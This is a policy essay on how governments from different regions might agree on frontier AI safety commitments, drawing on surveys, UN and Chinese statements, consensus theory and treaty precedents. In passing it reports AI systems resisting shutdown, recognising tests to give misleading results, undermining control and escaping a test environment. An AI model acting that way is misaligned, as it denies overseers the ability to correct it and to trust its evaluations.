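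People in Brazil, India, China and South Africa ranked environmental risks first, as they had in every edition of the survey since 2021. People in the G7 countries ranked cyberattacks first, followed by an economic or financial crisis and disinformation. AI rose 12 places in the G7 ranking between 2021 and 2025, but only five in the other four countries. The pollsters listed AI together with "autonomous robots", so some respondents may have been thinking of armed drones.

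There is some evidence that people in these four large non-Western countries give AI a lower priority than people in the G7 do, although they too are becoming more worried. This is a difference of degree, which fits the scope complaint much better than the content complaint.

Westerners also disagree about the ranking, as the Oxford scholars showed when they welcomed the Paris statement. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argued that governments and researchers with limited resources should address more urgent harms first.

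### Chinese officials on losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about AI escaping human control before China had a diplomatic AI organisation to promote. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a safety framework produced under the Cyberspace Administration of China in September 2024 said nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. A further framework, released by October 2026, warned that AI might begin to accelerate its own development, according to Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

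Some of this has become practical guidance. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies told developers of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. They also said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Guidance like this puts a burden on Chinese companies, so it is better evidence of real concern than a speech to a foreign audience.

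China's leaders have since adopted the theme. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July that AI should always remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he repeated the point at the White House on 24 September, the same day Donald Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that two days later the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI planned for November.

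The strongest wording came in November, in an essay on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. The essay said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, and could even threaten human survival. Anthropic's researchers had been giving similar warnings.

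Sceptics have two good reasons to doubt how far this agreement goes. First, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that Xi made his Shanghai appeal while promoting WAICO, which China wants as a counterweight to the United States in setting AI norms. Talk of human control is an easy way for Beijing to look responsible. Second, according to Thorbecke, when American companies called for AI development to slow down, Beijing dismissed some of their warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back.

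But competition can't be the only motive. China's government teaches its own regulators and Party officials about loss of control, which it would be unlikely to do if it regarded the idea as an American invention designed to slow China down. China also has its own reasons to worry. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that the strongest American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. An American security official would probably describe the danger of AI-assisted hacking in similar terms, but with Chinese models in mind.

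### Scientists from China and the West

Scientists agreed on common wording before governments did. Since October 2023 a group of Chinese and Western researchers has met as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and issued joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. In Venice that September they called AI safety a global public good and asked states to prepare together for emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025 they warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' efforts to control them, and asked developers to show that systems are safe before deploying them.

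Several participants also co-wrote a paper in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024). Its co-authors included three prominent figures at Tsinghua University in Beijing: the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the engineer Ya-Qin Zhang, and Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who has advised the Chinese government on AI.

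A critic could say, with some justification, that Chinese scientists learned this concern from the West. Research for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025 described China's AI safety association as an example of foreign ideas spreading into a different political system and changing form there. Yao also spent decades at American universities before moving to Tsinghua. But rejecting the concern because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy, and Chinese researchers can test for themselves whether a model resists being shut down.

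A bigger weakness is that most participants in the dialogues came from China, North America and Europe. Their agreement shows that experts in the places that build frontier models share the concern, but it is much weaker evidence about views in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

### The UN panel's July 2026 report

The UN's scientific panel partly fills that gap, because its 40 members come from every region. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI. It notes that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and could produce misleading results. It also says that the gap between what AI can do and what people can manage might lead to catastrophic outcomes.

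The panel gave at least as much attention to current harms. It described AI-made images of child sexual abuse, deepfakes used against women, and chatbot conversations linked to deaths. It observed that many such harms fall hardest on people already disadvantaged, but did not rank them against loss of control. The members serve in a personal capacity and agreed only broadly on the report, so the report is evidence of what experts think and doesn't commit their governments.

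The panel's findings on capacity matter most for the Global South. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. Panel member Song Haitao of the Shanghai AI Research Institute told the Geneva dialogue that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical evaluation, safety audits and standard-setting, according to Xinhua. Both findings support a complaint by Costa Rica's science minister at the same meeting.

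### What the ethics documents can show

Before there were surveys about frontier AI, scholars looked for shared values by comparing AI ethics guidelines. In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 sets of guidelines and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Transparency appeared in 73 and avoiding harm in 60. More than a third of the guidelines came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had produced any independently of an international organisation.

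Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, a largely Brazilian team, repeated the exercise with 200 documents in 2023. Transparency was again the most common principle, followed by reliability and safety, which appeared in roughly three-quarters of the texts. About two-thirds of the documents came from North America and Western Europe, and fewer than one in twenty came from Africa, South America and Oceania combined.

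These counts show that the people who wrote guidelines used similar words and mostly lived in a few rich countries. The counts are weak evidence about frontier AI, because "safety" in a 2019 guideline usually meant a product that worked reliably. They also give a company's web page the same weight as a government's policy.

In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The 2026 panel found dozens of ethics and human rights instruments in use, but described them as fragmented, concentrated among a few corporations and rarely tested for their effects.

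Two texts had much broader authorship. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics, which includes the principle that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The continental strategy that the African Union adopted in 2024 covers risks but is mainly about using AI for development. African governments later expressed the same order of priorities in Geneva.

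### Where the agreement ends

Xi, the UN panel's experts, and leaders as different as those of Kenya, Singapore and Finland support keeping AI under human control. Preventing AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction seems to have similar support, since ministers from Nigeria, Indonesia and India accepted that aim at Seoul. Nobody has polled the public in most poor countries on either aim, so the evidence for wide agreement comes more from officials and experts than from ordinary people. Still, there is little sign that any society regards losing control of AI, or its use to build such weapons, as acceptable.

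A drafter who shows that severe risks from AI are real has not yet shown that they should come first for money and attention. People in poorer countries tend to expect more good from AI and have more pressing worries, and many Western researchers would also start with present harms.

Some parts of the safety agenda do divide countries over values. The Qiushi essay argued that the United States and Europe start from individual rights, while developing countries balance those rights against the public interest and care more about a fair chance to develop. That is a sweeping claim about well over a hundred countries, and Sen's reply to "Asian values" applies to it too. More usefully, the essay listed the issues on which it said this difference kept governments from agreeing on red lines: autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data. It treated the escape of frontier models separately, as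 a danger that crosses borders and that no country can handle alone.

Beijing is hostile to American calls to slow AI development, and India insists on every nation's right to build its own models, because both are concerned about who would be ahead when development slowed. Either government could object without doubting that AI could escape control.

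## Choosing the reasons a commitment gives

Governments that agree on preventing a disaster can still disagree about why they should prevent it. Most treaties open with a preamble that sets out the parties' reasons and aims. A preamble creates no duties, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, governments and courts use it to interpret the duties in the rest of the treaty. In Dubai, one sentence added to the preamble helped break up the conference. The drafter of a commitment on frontier AI therefore has to decide which reasons it should give, and whether it needs any beyond the harm it prevents.

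### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on why

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) argued that a democracy can hold together despite its citizens' different religions and philosophies because they can all support the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives the example of the Second Vatican Council. The Council endorsed religious freedom in 1965 on the basis of human dignity, which Catholics know from scripture and reason. A Muslim or an atheist could endorse the same freedom on other grounds.

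Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that rests only on each side's interests and so lasts until the balance of power shifts. A government that accepts tests on frontier models only because its rival is ahead has a reason to abandon them once it takes the lead. A government that accepts them because it fears an engineered virus still has that reason whoever is ahead. Rawls would probably have classed that fear as an interest too, but it is a much steadier one.

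Rawls was writing about constitutional democracies, whose citizens share centuries of democratic thought. States have no such common tradition, so an overlapping consensus among them is looser than the one he described.

Charles Taylor's *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), written for a workshop in Bangkok three years after Asian ministers had met there, applied the idea across cultures. Taylor hoped for an "unforced consensus" in which societies accept the same norms of conduct but still disagree about what justifies them. He argued that Western talk of rights combines a legal form with a philosophy. In the legal form, a person owns a protection, can waive it and has a part in enforcing it. The philosophy puts individuals and their consent first. Nearly every society thinks killing is wrong, but not all express this as a right to life that each person owns. A country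 might therefore adopt the legal form without the philosophy, or protect the same people by other legal means. Taylor suspected that both the form and the philosophy would need some changes.

Drafters often look for a neutral word for the value everyone shares, but Taylor thought they might never find one. He recounted that the Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma objected even to "human dignity", because it was a favourite term of Western philosophy, and proposed the pursuit of spiritual and material well-being instead. Taylor found that too vague. But he didn't think the parties needed a neutral word, because they only have to agree on conduct.

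Judges have to decide cases together without sharing a philosophy. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called their solution an incompletely theorised agreement, in which they agree on the result and a modest reason for it without settling the deeper question. People can likewise agree to protect an endangered species when some feel a duty to nature, others want stable ecosystems, and others hope for new medicines.

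Sunstein used the same term for agreement on a broad principle among people who disagree about what it requires. They may all think murder is wrong and still disagree about abortion. Legislators do something similar when they require a regulation to be "feasible" and leave officials to work out what that means. Most AI declarations are agreements of this sort, whereas a rule that a company must run a certain test before releasing a model is an agreement on a particular practice.

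Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea to AI policy. They were concerned with the division between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more advanced systems, rather than with a cultural division. They thought an incompletely theorised agreement made sense where the practical problem was urgent and nobody could settle the underlying dispute soon. For example, two researchers can support the same limits on publishing dangerous research, one because criminals could use it to exploit vulnerable people and the other because she fears the open release of very powerful AI. The division resembles the one between Orembo's list of African harms and the safety institutes' list, so the method may help with complaints about scope as well as content.

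ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), researchers in Britain and China, made the argument about cultures in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They thought misunderstanding caused more of the mistrust between East and West than people supposed. Many Westerners, for instance, believed that China was giving every citizen a single social credit score, when the system was a collection of separate schemes. They also argued that governments need common rules only on some subjects, such as military AI, and that countries may reasonably weigh the trade-offs differently in others, such as health care. Governments can often agree on a common rule without agreeing on ethics. They suggested starting with outcomes to avoid, since every culture values safety.

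The paper's example, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, is weaker than it looks because no state that has nuclear weapons has joined. The treaty shows that countries with different philosophies can agree to ban weapons none of them has, and most countries could agree to ban frontier models in the same way.

### What governments appealed to in Geneva

The first UN Dialogue in July 2026 gives some evidence of which reasons governments choose for themselves. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compared their statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Turkey's nor Japan's statement mentioned human rights.

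The Group of 77 and China (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It wanted money, technology and training, and proposed to judge the Global Dialogue by whether more developing countries got them. The South Centre, a research body run by developing countries, used almost the same phrase in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and asked for benefit-sharing. It also warned that poorer countries could end up dependent on foreign systems trained on their own national data. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) spoke of individuals and "their dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being". In an earlier session, its *EU Statement* had described international law and human rights online as "the common minimum base" for making national rules compatible.

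The record doesn't show that the Global South rejects human rights as a basis for AI rules. Uruguay read out the G77 statement, but it cited human rights law when it spoke for itself. Two months earlier, at a preparatory meeting in New York, the Group of 77 and China (2026) had said that AI should respect human rights. Japan belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 countries that also includes Ghana and Kenya. According to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*, the coalition wanted AI governance firmly anchored in human rights law. Lara Castro (2026), in her *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reminded governments that the Global Digital Compact, which they had adopted at the UN in 2024, already based cooperation on AI on human rights law.

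More probably, the omission shows what so many governments were willing to discuss in their limited time together. Human rights would not have brought these governments into the talks, though most of them could accept a mention.

### Five reasons to choose from

A commitment on frontier AI could appeal to human rights, the prevention of physical harm, state security and sovereignty, human control, or development.

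| Reason given | Complaint it answers best | Who may refuse | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Scope, for people who worry about surveillance and discrimination | Governments that expect outsiders to judge how they rule | The world as a whole, since a risk to everybody gives no particular person a case to bring |
| Preventing physical harm | Content | Few openly, though governments with other priorities may not bother | People harmed without injury, for example by an unfair refusal of credit |
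| State security and sovereignty | Content, for governments wary of liberal language | Governments whose voters and courts insist on rights | Citizens whom their own state harms |
| Human control | Content | Governments that find the danger far-fetched | People harmed by whoever is in control |
| Development | Distribution, and much of scope | Rich governments that would have to pay | Everyone, if no limits on models come with it |

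When a commitment cites human rights as its reason, citizens can invoke them against their own government. Human rights are also the reason most exposed to a charge of imperialism, although the critics don't always want less of them. An essay on Africa from Chatham House condemned the European Union's AI Act as an unwelcome imposition of individualist values on societies that prize community. But it also called for an internationally developed human rights framework for AI, with much of its content coming from the Global South. Deleting rights from an agreement would not meet the essay's objection, which was that other people should help write the framework and that it should include a wider list of values.

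Preventing physical harm assumes only that people want to stay alive, but it is too narrow a reason for frontier AI commitments, because an AI agent can empty bank accounts or copy health records without injuring anyone. Preventing harm in general covers these cases but is less neutral than it sounds. In *Lost in Translation*, people who work with AI say that ethics frameworks often fail abroad because they build in one culture's idea of harm. This is a serious problem for rules about insults, modesty or privacy, but a much smaller one for rules about nerve gas.

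State security appeals to governments that dislike being lectured, but the concern for sovereignty that leads them to sign an agreement can also lead them to resist verification. A government can sign because foreign AI threatens its power grid, then cite sovereignty when asked to allow tests of its own companies' models.

Human control has the widest support in speeches, partly because it has two meanings. When Xi Jinping and the Finnish president call for it, they mean that people must be able to stop an AI system that resists. In its May statement, the G77 asked for "meaningful human oversight" in areas that affect people's rights and well-being, which sounds more like having an official review a machine's decision about a pension. Both groups would support a text that required only "human control", but they would be committing to different things, and a dictator with perfect control of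 his AI would meet the requirement.

Appealing to development answers the complaint that governments made most often in Geneva, and the EJIL: Talk! post described access to technology as the one recurring theme that might produce real commitments. But development alone gives nobody a reason to test or halt a model. The New Delhi declaration, which was built around development, illustrates this. A drafter can link development to safety by arguing that an epidemic or an attack on a power grid would undo years of progress, most of all in countries with weak hospitals. That argument is sound, but it doesn't provide computing power to a finance minister who asked for it.

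### The case against thin reasons

Drafters may be tempted to give almost no reasons for a commitment if every strong reason loses some party's support. Pak-Hang Wong objected in 2009 that shared norms with separate justifications risk becoming so "thin" that they lose all moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is sturdier when several traditions independently support it, but agreed with Wong that an agreement reached for reasons with little moral content would be worrying. So the supporting arguments have to exist, even if the agreement doesn't state them. A drafter can check whether anyone has argued for the rule to a domestic audience in Confucian, Islamic or socialist terms, rather than assume that a lack of objections means support.

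Vague agreement also tends to break down when somebody has to apply it. Stix and Maas compared a certification scheme that lists its safety tests with a promise that developers will "ensure responsible AI development". They considered such a vague promise the worst outcome, because it discourages people from arguing about their differences and doesn't tell anyone what to do. Even a more precise agreement can be brittle, because parties who never discussed their reasons can't predict which new case will divide them.

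The more serious objection is that a safety agreement without protections for rights can be used to justify surveillance. Suppose a treaty obliges governments to stop people from using AI to plan terrorist attacks. One government might order AI companies to store every conversation, link it to the user's identity card and report suspicious questions to the police. If its law defines terrorism to include organising a strike, it could use the treaty as an excuse to monitor trade unionists, who could cite nothing in the text in reply. Critics made much the same complaint about the UN cybercrime treaty. In Geneva, the Freedom Online Coalition listed unlawful surveillance and censorship among AI's risks, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*.

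A government's signature also does not show that the people affected accepted the bargain. The Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) records a warning from Donald Emmerson, a participant in the Bangkok workshop, that Taylor's idea arose in liberal democracies and that authoritarian states leave little room for reaching such a consensus. An agreement that such a state signs freely may still be forced on its people.

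The best reply is to prohibit specific outcomes. Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more particular. Governments don't need a theory of autonomy to agree that no AI model should copy itself onto stolen computers, just as drivers don't need a theory of punishment to accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. A specific rule also gives governments less of an excuse to spy. Testing whether a model can design a nerve agent means examining the model, while a general duty to "prevent misuse" encourages governments to examine its users.

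Rights can then limit what governments may do to carry out the rule, without being the reason for it. UNESCO's Article 12 sets a similar limit on appeals to cultural diversity. A government that would never sign a treaty founded on individual liberty may accept a sentence saying the treaty does not reduce its existing obligations.

China has welcomed broad statements and avoided specific duties, although Sunstein's theory predicts that governments with different philosophies will find particular rules easier to accept than general principles. This is probably because China's reluctance was never about philosophy. Precise rules make agreement easier when people disagree over reasons, but harder when they disagree over who will bear the burdens, because the rules make those burdens visible.

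### One testing clause, written twice

Suppose a treaty is to require independent tests before companies release frontier models. A drafter could base the clause on liberal values:

> The Parties, affirming the dignity and autonomy of the individual and the principles of democracy, agree that no developer within their jurisdiction shall release a frontier model until an independent body has tested it and found no unacceptable risk to fundamental rights or democratic values.

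Or the drafter could name the harms:

> No developer within a Party's jurisdiction shall release a frontier model until an independent body has tested whether the model can (a) give a person without specialist training substantial help in making a biological or chemical weapon, (b) break into protected computer systems without human direction, or (c) copy itself to computers that its operator does not control. Before release, the developer shall also show that its safeguards prevent these outcomes. Nothing in this article authorises a Party to monitor private communications or reduces its obligations under international human rights law.

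The duty to test before release is the same in both. The governments' past signatures and speeches suggest how each might respond.

| Government | Clause based on liberal values | Clause based on named harms |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, since it is close to European law | Yes, though it would fight to keep the last sentence |
| Japan | Probably, despite its silence on rights in Geneva | Yes |
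| India | Doubtful, because foreigners could use it to grade Indian democracy | Possible, since it accepted similar aims at Seoul, if newcomers face the same test as today's leaders |
| Nigeria | Possible, but the clause offers it little | Possible, since it also signed at Seoul, though it would ask for access to useful AI |
| China | No | Possible if a Chinese body does the testing |
| United States | No, under the present administration | Not as a treaty, perhaps as a voluntary promise |

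China's row needs some explanation. Under the liberal clause, its government would have to affirm democracy as the signatories understand it and withhold models that fell short. Chinese thinking about safety already includes the harms in the other clause, and the last sentence need not be an obstacle, because China signed the UN cybercrime treaty, which contains a comparable one. The likely obstacle is the requirement that safeguards work, since users can remove them from the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish. Pakistan and other countries that rely on free models would have the same objection. Changing the stated reasons would not meet it, because it concerns how models are distributed.

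The choice of reasons makes little difference to whether the United States would join a binding treaty, because the administration rejects global rules on AI whatever their justification. It could matter for a voluntary text. An earlier administration accepted a list of similar dangers at Seoul, and American officials can defend a test for biological weapons to voters who are not interested in UN principles.

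The liberal clause would also divide its natural supporters. If a model refused to write an abusive joke about a religion, an American assessor might see the refusal as censorship and so a risk to free expression. A German assessor, applying the clause just as honestly, might fail a model that wrote the joke. Assessors of the named harms would disagree too, mainly over how much help is "substantial", but they could narrow their disagreement by experiment. For example, they could give two groups of biology students the same laboratory problem, let only one group use the model, and compare the results.

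The clause that names harms, however, would do nothing for a market trader in Nairobi whom a credit-scoring system has rejected. The liberal clause might help, if the system ran on a frontier model and the assessor looked for discrimination. The last sentence of the named-harms clause only preserves rights that people already have, so a citizen of a country that recognises few rights gains very little from it. Campaigners who want more would be right to ask for it, preferably in a separate article, so that if a government refuses that article, everyone still gets the tests.

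The clause would still need a preamble. P. C. Chang's approach in 1948 was to leave out the contested reasons, and a sentence saying that the parties want to prevent these three outcomes would follow his example. Listing everyone's reasons, with a line each for rights, security, control and development, would please more delegations at first, but governments could later use each line to argue about what the duties mean. A line on sovereignty is the most dangerous, because a government could quote it to keep testers out.

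## Choosing the obligations, the forum and the voting rule

A drafter who lists the harms must also specify who has to run the tests, and many governments will sign the agreement only if they get something in return. The drafter must also decide where governments will negotiate the agreement and how many must ratify it before it takes effect. These choices involve values less than the preamble does, but most complaints about double standards, distribution and authorship arise from them.

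### Whom the rule binds

A rule can avoid singling out countries by using a trigger, a measurable fact about a model that creates a duty for its developer. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Reaching the Californian threshold in three months would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. Few companies can do that, and the rule applies to them wherever they are based.

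Regulators can estimate compute before a model exists, but a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. When EU negotiators agreed on theirs in December 2023, perhaps two or three models exceeded it, and by mid-2025 more than 30 did. Developers also find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. By then a dangerous model could fall below California's threshold while many harmless ones exceeded it.

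A capability trigger, such as being able to give an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, is much closer to what governments fear. But somebody has to run the test, and the UN panel warned that models are getting better at recognising tests. The two triggers work best together:

1. A developer tells the testing body before it starts a training run above the compute line.
2. Testers check the finished model for the named abilities.
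3. If the model has one of them, the developer must show that its safeguards work before anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff.
4. If the developer can't show this, the model stays out of use.

The testing body would also need the power to call in a smaller model for testing, because companies can train small models on the output of large ones. The European Commission has a similar power.

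If the United States and China wrote such a rule, it would apply to their own companies first, which would answer a complaint about double standards better than any assurance could. But the two governments may be tempted to cover only new models, so that their companies could keep existing ones on the market, or to exempt national security, as the Council of Europe's AI convention allows its parties to do. Under a national security exemption, the American and Chinese armed forces could use models that had failed a test a Kenyan company had to pass.

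A promise to halt development needs even more care. Suppose the leader's largest training run took 10²⁷ operations and a newcomer's took 10²⁵. If the agreement caps everyone's runs at 10²⁷, the leader can't train anything larger, but the newcomer can still scale up a hundredfold. If the agreement instead bans all new runs above 10²⁵ from a certain date, the leader keeps its existing model and the newcomer can never match it. Both rules sound like a halt and neither names a country, but only the ban would have the effect that worried Pakistan's foreign minister.

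### The nuclear bargain

Equal rules do little for a country that has no frontier developer and wants the benefits of AI. It will expect something in return for signing, and the best-known attempt to provide this in a security treaty is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons.

That treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualified were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets international inspectors check its nuclear material. In return, the parties promise in Article IV to cooperate on peaceful nuclear technology and in Article VI to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament.

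India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had no bomb in 1967, so it could join only by promising never to have one, while China, which had defeated it in a border war five years earlier, kept its own. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister and soon afterwards foreign minister, published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". India objected partly because it wanted the bomb, but the charge accurately described the treaty's text.

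Nearly every other state joined anyway. The treaty's defenders can point to the fall in the world's nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today. But most of those cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow, and the five still own nearly all the warheads. When the parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, the states without weapons gave up the threat to let it lapse, which was their best means of pressing the five on Article VI. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology, at American urging, exempted India from their ban on sales to states that do not accept full inspections. India therefore got much of the Article IV benefit without giving up its weapons.

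An AI agreement could avoid some of this by stating each benefit as an amount with a deadline and by running for a fixed term, so that countries still waiting for promised benefits could decline to renew it. It should also avoid giving outsiders better terms than members.

### Vaccines in return for viruses

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization's member states adopted in May 2025, is more precise about benefits. Poorer countries feared a repeat of COVID-19. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, reported that they worried about handing over pathogens and data and then being unable to get the vaccines that companies made from them.

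Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), therefore ties the two together. Countries are to share samples and genetic sequences quickly and, "on an equal footing", to share the benefits. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its production available to the WHO as it is made. At least half of that would be donated, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. All parts of the system must start at the same time, so no country has to send samples before the vaccine contracts exist.

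But the negotiators left the definitions and contract terms to an annex, which is still unfinished. The agreement opens for signature only when the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and takes effect after 60 ratifications, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). The Assembly was due to consider the annex in May 2026 but gave the negotiators another year.

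*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models. The Africa Group wants countries that supply pathogens to keep control of the samples and raw data, and wants users to accept binding terms early. The European Union wants to connect existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with different kinds of access for different users. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that applying full contractual duties from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

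Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that positions were converging slowly but visibly in September, though a few delegations saw no reason to rush. In November governments repeated that they intended to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). A year and a half after the agreement's adoption, countries still cannot sign it because the annex is unfinished. They agreed on the slogan of equal footing much more easily than on the contract that would carry it out.

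Poorer countries also have more to bargain with in a pandemic than they do over AI. A new virus may appear on their territory, and vaccine makers need the samples, but AI developers can train a model without permission from a country like Barbados. In AI negotiations, these countries can offer their signatures, sites for data centres, minerals, data in their languages, and a willingness to police altered open-weight models. These are worth something to the leading powers, but probably not enough to secure a fifth of anyone's production in return.

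### Access that a government can cut off

Many governments most want access to the models themselves, and the summer of 2026 showed how quickly they can lose it. In June President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, citing national security, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report reprinted by News Times. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos, finds flaws in software, which helps defenders repair their systems but could also help attackers break into them. Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, and that they returned on 1 July.

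At their summit in the French town of Evian that month, G7 leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use such models to strengthen their cyberdefences. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the technology executives there that EU access to the best models was in both sides' interest. Rich American allies therefore had much the same grievance as Pakistan for nearly three weeks.

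The American worry about attacks was reasonable, but the order sorted users by nationality rather than by how they intended to use the model. A "trusted partners" scheme would have a similar fault if Washington chose the partners for their loyalty. A power grid operator in Lagos faces the same hackers as one in Lyon, but Nigeria had no seat at Evian.

If an AI agreement promises access, the promise has to bind the developer's government as well as the developer. A workable clause might let the government suspend a user at once for misuse, but require it to give 90 days' notice and obtain an independent ruling before cutting off a whole country.

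Governments could offer other benefits too, and they differ in what they would put at risk.

| Benefit | What a recipient could do with it | Could the giver take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Decide which models to admit, and warn its own agencies | Only future reports | Details of a dangerous test could teach an attacker |
| Use of a model on the developer's computers | Find flaws in its own systems and build services | Yes, overnight | Misuse, though the developer can watch for it |
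| Compute | Train and test its own models | Hardly, once the chips have arrived | The recipient could train a dangerous model |
| Money for testers and regulators | Check developers' claims and study local harms | Only future payments | Waste |

Test results and funding for testers are the easiest things to give, and they would address Costa Rica's complaint that the evidence on risk comes from a few places. Like the ozone fund, they would cost the leaders very little compared with what is at stake. They probably would not satisfy Nigeria, which wanted to use AI, or India, which wants to build it. Negotiators would also have to offer governments like Nigeria's access to models, and perhaps offer India free testing of new models or a share of compute at a site with inspectors.

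### Two powers, a club or everyone

The same clause can look like a sensible precaution or an imposition depending on where governments write it. Three recent efforts show the range.

| | US–China incident channel | Council of Europe AI convention | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Announced within a week of the first AI talks | Open since September 2024, not yet in force | First session 11 months after its creation, no obligations yet |
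| Share of the world's AI compute | About 90% | About 5% so far, at least 80% if the United States ratifies | All of it, in principle |
| Exposure to the authorship complaint | High if the two make rules for others | Considerable, since 57 of the world's states took part in drafting | Low |

The compute shares come from the Paris Peace Forum's estimates.

The United States and China moved quickly on AI talks partly because they had settled so few of the details. They held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later, on 25 September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Its fact sheet did not define an incident, though it did record that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was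 also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The channel places no obligations on other countries, so nobody can fairly call it an imposition. Other governments have a different grievance: an AI agent could escape from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou and cause damage in Australia, whose government would have no right to a warning. The United States and China could promise to pass alerts on to any country affected. It is doubtful that Washington would agree, given that Michael Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

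The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the best example of a club that others may join. The Council says its 46 members drafted the convention with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Peru. In October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories. None was from Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia. Uruguay was the only one from Latin America, although four other countries in the region had helped draft the convention.

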